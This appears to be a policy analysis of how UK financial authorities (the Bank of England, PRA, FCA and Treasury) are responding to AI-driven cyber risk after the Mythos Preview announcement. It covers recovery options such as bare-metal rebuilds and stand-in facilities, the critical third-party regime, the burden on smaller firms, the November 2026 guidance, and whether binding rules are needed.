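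The authorities also suggested that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. This advice is riskier because a defence that might stop an intruder by isolating a suspicious server within seconds could isolate a healthy payment server just as fast after a false alarm. A bank could limit the danger by letting the software act alone on office laptops and having a person decide whether to isolate payment systems, but this would slow the response where an attack would do most harm.

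On response and recovery, the authorities wrote in their May statement that firms should be able to recover quickly, and referred them to practices that the regulators had published in October 2025, almost six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This was the oldest advice the statement relied on, and the FPC would soon question whether the existing standard for recovery was good enough.

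### The recovery practices of October 2025

The regulators drew these practices from firms' own assessments of their resilience, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025). For example, Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that in their impact tolerances, the most mature firms considered the value and volume of the business affected as well as the length of the disruption.

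Measuring the value and volume of affected payments, as well as the length of an outage, matters because two outages of equal length can do very different harm. A three-hour outage could delay 5,000 small transfers on a quiet Sunday, or 400,000 wage payments on the last Friday of the month. These measures also better prepare a bank to decide which payments to send first, a decision that participants in the Bank's 2024 stress test found difficult.

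*Effective practices* (Bank of England, 2025) gives examples of what some firms do, and the regulators only "encourage" others to review them. The examples come from self-assessments, which are weaker evidence than a successful recovery because a firm can describe an impressive plan that fails the first time its staff need it.

### Rebuilding from nothing, or running a stand-in

Bailey told the committee that the Bank was considering whether to expect more of the systems behind services critical to UK financial stability. His two examples of what it might expect were a "bare metal rebuild" in an isolated environment and a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service. He did not estimate the cost of either.

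In a bare-metal rebuild, engineers start with computers that have no software on them. They install the operating system, applications and settings from trusted copies, then load the data. They work in an environment cut off from the bank's normal network, so that an attacker still inside that network cannot reach the new system. This lets a bank recover when it no longer trusts any of its existing machines. Restoring an ordinary backup is usually quicker, but an attacker who has been in the network for a month may have tampered with the backups or left a hidden way back in.

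The bank bears much of the cost before any attack, because it has to reserve spare computers, protect clean copies of its software and rehearse the rebuild. It must also update those copies whenever it patches the live system, so more patching makes this option more expensive.

The biggest limitation of rebuilding is time. If a payment service runs on 400 servers that each take two hours to rebuild, and engineers can rebuild ten at once, the work takes 80 hours, more than three days, before anyone has checked the data. If automation lets them rebuild 100 at once, it takes eight hours, and a bank that starts early enough might still make that day's critical payments. Unless engineers first find and fix the flaw that let the attacker in, the rebuilt system will contain it too. A bank also cannot rebuild a system that belongs to its cloud provider.

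A stand-in facility is a separate, simpler system that keeps a few services going while the main one is down. It might handle only wages, house purchases and payments that other banks urgently need. Engineers could then take three days to rebuild the main system carefully instead of rushing a suspect system back into use.

The bank would in effect be paying for a second payment system that it hopes never to use. Several banks could share one to save money, but a single break-in could then leave them all without a backup. The backup should also run on different software from the main system, which adds to the cost, because otherwise one flaw could disable both.

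Keeping the facility's balances accurate is the harder problem. If the facility copies balances from the main system every few seconds, it may copy an attacker's changes as well. If it copies them once a night, the balances can be almost a day old, and the bank may pay out money that a customer has already spent. Staff would have to correct such errors later and reconcile every payment the facility made.

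Either option would mean large investments. In its November stability report, the Bank said firms face significant investments, including in keeping critical services available during severe disruption, AI and new encryption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026).

### Critical third parties

A rebuild or a stand-in can't fully protect a bank if its suppliers fail, so the authorities have also started to oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury designates these suppliers as "critical third parties" because their failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system.

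Bailey told the Treasury Committee on 9 July to expect the first designations within days. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, reported that the Treasury had chosen those four companies, with oversight to begin on 13 July. On 17 November the Treasury added five more, including the asset manager BlackRock and the financial data company Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

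The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these companies and work with them on risks to the whole system. A bank can ask its cloud provider how it would restore that bank's service, but it cannot find out whether the provider could restore 300 customers at the same time. Regulators can ask that question on behalf of all of them.

Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for the loss of any of them, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The article also lists the legal names of the first four companies the Treasury designated, which are British or European subsidiaries of American groups. Some of the engineers and executives regulators most need to question may therefore work in another country, for a parent company that the Treasury did not designate.

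The Treasury has deliberately kept the list short. It described its approach as targeted and proportionate, and said it could add companies if the UK's resilience required it, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft, Google, Amazon и Oracle попали под пристальный надзор британских регуляторов* (2026). Regulators have asked for views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

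An important supplier can therefore stay outside the regime. A company that runs the accounts of eight building societies could cut off all their customers at once, yet still be too small to threaten the national financial system. Open-source code may be used by every bank but have no company behind it for the Treasury to designate. Bailey acknowledged part of this gap, writing that the authorities must be mindful of suppliers that fall below the threshold, particularly because some serve several sectors.

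This is a serious limitation, because in the FPC's shared-supplier scenario the large firms and suppliers adapt well and the weaknesses are elsewhere. The regime covers some of the biggest suppliers, which tend to have the most money and engineers. For smaller suppliers, the authorities still rely on the banks that buy from them.

Banks also depend on energy and telecoms companies, which financial regulators do not supervise. Bailey hoped the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make those sectors more resilient, if it was implemented effectively.

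### Smaller firms

The May statement was for regulated firms of every size, but small firms will find much of it harder to carry out. Suppose a building society has four security staff and 60 suppliers, and properly checking each supplier takes two days a year. The checks would take 120 of the team's 880 working days, or about 14%. At a large bank with 400 security staff and 1,000 suppliers, they would take only about 2% of the team's time.

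The October 2025 practices came mainly from large, complex firms, although the regulators thought the principles would often apply more widely. For example, a small firm can rank its payments by urgency, but it probably cannot afford its own stand-in facility. Bailey suggested the stronger recovery options only for systems critical to financial stability.

Depending on suppliers also has advantages. If 30 small firms rent the same banking system, the supplier's mistakes affect all of them, but it can also install a fix once for all of them, with more engineers than any of the firms could hire. The firms then have less patching to do and can spend more time checking that the supplier is competent and planning for its failure.

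Bailey wrote that the Bank had "actively engaged" with non-systemic firms about frontier AI, but did not say what it had offered them. The FCA warned in the autumn that firms' existing controls could not keep up with the risks from AI (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). A firm with four security staff would benefit more from a supplier that patches on time or a ready-made tool than from such a warning.

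### The November consultation

In his letter, Bailey also promised a consultation on managing cyber risk. The three regulators published it on 19 November as draft guidance, and firms have until 26 February 2027 to respond. The draft covers governance, incident response, recovery and supply chains. It builds on existing requirements and introduces no new obligations, according to *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* (Seers, 2026).

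The regulators thought it would be most relevant to firms that both the PRA and the FCA regulate, mainly banks, building societies and insurers. They also advised payment companies, electronic money firms and investment exchanges to follow it, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026).

On the same day, the FCA published a count of cyber incidents reported by financial firms. There were 38 in October 2026, up 52% from 25 in May 2025, the previous 18-month peak. The only higher month in five years was June 2023, with 49, when attackers exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit. October's rise fits the increase in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen since September, but the count includes all kinds of cyber incidents. As with the Japanese figures, one badly secured supplier could also account for much of the rise.

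### The AI practices of 19 November

The regulators published their advice on AI separately, as "effective practices" that are neither binding nor open to formal consultation. According to Financial News, they wrote that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months.

The main recommendation was to replace periodic patching with "exposure management". This means looking continuously for anything an attacker could use, including wrong settings as well as software flaws, starting with internet-facing systems and working inwards. If a bank scans its network once a month, a server exposed by mistake goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, which is far too long if attackers need only a few hours. Continuous scanning would reduce the delay but produce more findings for staff to handle.

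The regulators also encouraged "hot patching", in which software installs a fix automatically without interrupting the service. Banks would not have to wait for a quiet night to update their systems. A faulty hot patch can still break a payment system, so fixes need as much testing as before.

The regulators were more cautious about AI as a defence than the authorities had been in May. An AI system can give different answers when it assesses the same network twice, so staff have to validate its results. The regulators wrote that human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". An engineer who reviews 300 recommendations in an hour has 12 seconds for each, and is unlikely to change many of them. Because the oversight is risk-based, a bank can automate simple fixes and have its engineers concentrate on the payment system.

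In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said that handling security flaws and patching was the area where frontier AI had most increased management attention. The survey did not establish whether their firms had become faster at this work.

### What is binding

The most specific advice about AI has the least legal force:

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience rules, including impact tolerances | Before 2026 | Binding |
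| Recovery practices | October 2025 | Examples that firms are free to adopt |
| Joint statement | May 2026 | No new expectations; reinforces existing ones |
| CMORG guidance | June 2026 | Voluntary industry guidance |
| Critical third party regime | First designations in July 2026 | Binding on the designated suppliers |
| FCA observations on frontier AI | September 2026 | No new rules, guidance or expectations |
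| Cyber guidance | November 2026 | Draft; explains existing rules |
| AI practices | November 2026 | Not binding and outside the consultation |
| Reporting of incidents and suppliers | From March 2027 | Binding |

Banks had no legal duty to follow the May statement, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) read it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret existing rules. A supervisor could not penalise a bank simply for ignoring the statement. If the bank then breached its impact tolerance, however, the supervisor could ask why it had not taken the recommended steps.

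The reporting rules in the last row are the main new obligation on firms. The PRA's *SS1/26* (2026) explains how firms should report operational incidents that threaten their soundness, their policyholders or financial stability. The wider package also covers suppliers, and the FCA will let most firms that it alone regulates use a short form. Araullo's *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge* reports that the rules will apply to almost all regulated firms. The rules should give the authorities better evidence about attacks and outages, but they are not a response to Mythos, because the FCA had already consulted on them in December 2024.

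### Sharing information and access to models

Banks can reduce the work by learning from one another, and Bailey told the committee that more cooperation on sharing information might be needed. The Bank now has a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* covers "harness engineering", which means building controls and processes around a model to make its results useful and safe. A bank's harness might give the model a copy of the code instead of the live system, test each flaw the model reports, and send only confirmed flaws to an engineer.

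The FCA's September observations covered the same subject, noting that models were most effective with the right support around them, according to Regulation Tomorrow. This helps when access to a model is restricted, because a bank with early access can teach others how to build a good harness without giving them the model, and they can apply the lessons to whatever model they have. The bank has to be more careful about sharing details of unfixed flaws, since a leak would help attackers.

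The authorities have not promised banks access to the strongest models. Bailey defended some restriction on access as an important way to manage the risk, and encouraged firms to use the latest models available to them, as many already did. This is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the authorities' May advice. They suggested that banks consider defences as fast as AI-driven attacks, but AI companies and the US government decide which banks can use the best tools. In November the regulators added that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence", which is true but offers little reassurance to a bank that has been refused access.

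Another body, the Systemic Resilience Council, first met on 2 December. It brings together senior industry representatives and the Bank to coordinate responses to risks across the financial system. At the meeting, the Bank urged faster adoption of encryption that future quantum computers cannot break, according to Business Quarter, which cited a Reuters report based on two people briefed on the discussions. The NCSC's timetable for that work runs to 2035, but the FPC wants the most important firms to move faster. Banks will need some of the same engineers for new encryption and for faster patching, so the council may have to help them decide which to do first.

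### Work through the G7 and the Financial Stability Board

The Bank is also working on AI and cyber risk internationally, because banks in many countries use the same suppliers. It co-leads the G7's cyber expert group with the US Treasury, and Bailey wrote in July that the group planned to speed up and expand its work on AI. Working with the US could be especially useful to Britain, since many of the leading AI companies and largest cloud providers are based there.

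The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, had published twelve draft practices for the responsible use of AI in finance. One concerns cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier AI. The board cannot make law, so the practices will have an effect only where national regulators adopt them. They could still help banks that operate in several countries, which would otherwise have to explain their defences to regulators with different expectations.

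### Whether existing rules are enough

The main argument for keeping the present rules, which Bailey gave in his letter, is that they already require banks to prepare for harsher scenarios when the threat grows.

More detailed rules could also do harm. If regulators required banks to install every urgent fix within three days, a bank might install a poorly tested one to meet the deadline and stop its own payments. Rules also take a long time to make. The incident-reporting rules will take effect 27 months after the FCA consulted on them, and AI models may change a lot over a period that long. The regulators can revise their AI practices much faster because those practices are not binding.

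Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in November that "Our response shouldn't always be more rules", and that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like. Earlier, at roundtables in late 2025, most industry participants had also seen no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, according to a regulators' text on regalert.today. The participants came from insurers and banks of several sizes, according to QA Financial. Their opinion is weak evidence about the present threat because they met before the Mythos announcement and mainly discussed their own use of AI. Firms also have an interest in avoiding new costs.

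Parliament's Treasury Committee pressed for faster action before Mythos appeared. It called for the Treasury to start using the critical third party regime and for AI stress tests. The Treasury has since designated nine suppliers, and the Bank has scheduled an AI test for 2027. The committee's criticism may have influenced both decisions, although Mythos may have mattered more.

Advice alone will probably not be enough. CBEST testers kept finding the same basic weaknesses after the regulators began publishing them. Much of the advice is also hard to check. For example, the authorities asked firms to fix flaws "more quickly", and a bank could meet that request by cutting its average time from 60 days to 50.

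The case for a firm requirement is strongest for recovery, because much of the benefit goes to other people and even a well-run bank that follows its own interests may invest too little. As an invented example, suppose a stand-in facility costs a bank £20 million a year, and there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that stops its payments for several days. If the facility would then save the bank £400 million, it is worth £8 million a year to the bank, which would sensibly not build it. If it would also save customers and other firms £1.2 billion, the total benefit is £32 million a year, and the country would be better off with it.

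The Bank could write a narrow rule requiring the few firms whose payment or settlement systems matter most to show that they can provide a minimum service by the end of the day after losing their main system. Firms could choose how to do this, for example with a stand-in system or a fast rebuild. Because the rule would specify the result rather than the technology, a new AI model would not make it out of date. For patching, guidance and close supervision suit better than a fixed deadline, because the right speed depends on the flaw and the system.

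The Bank would have to start soon. The findings of its 2027 stress test may not appear until the summer of 2028. If the Bank waited for them, and the rule then took as long as the one on incident reporting, banks would not have to comply until the autumn of 2030.
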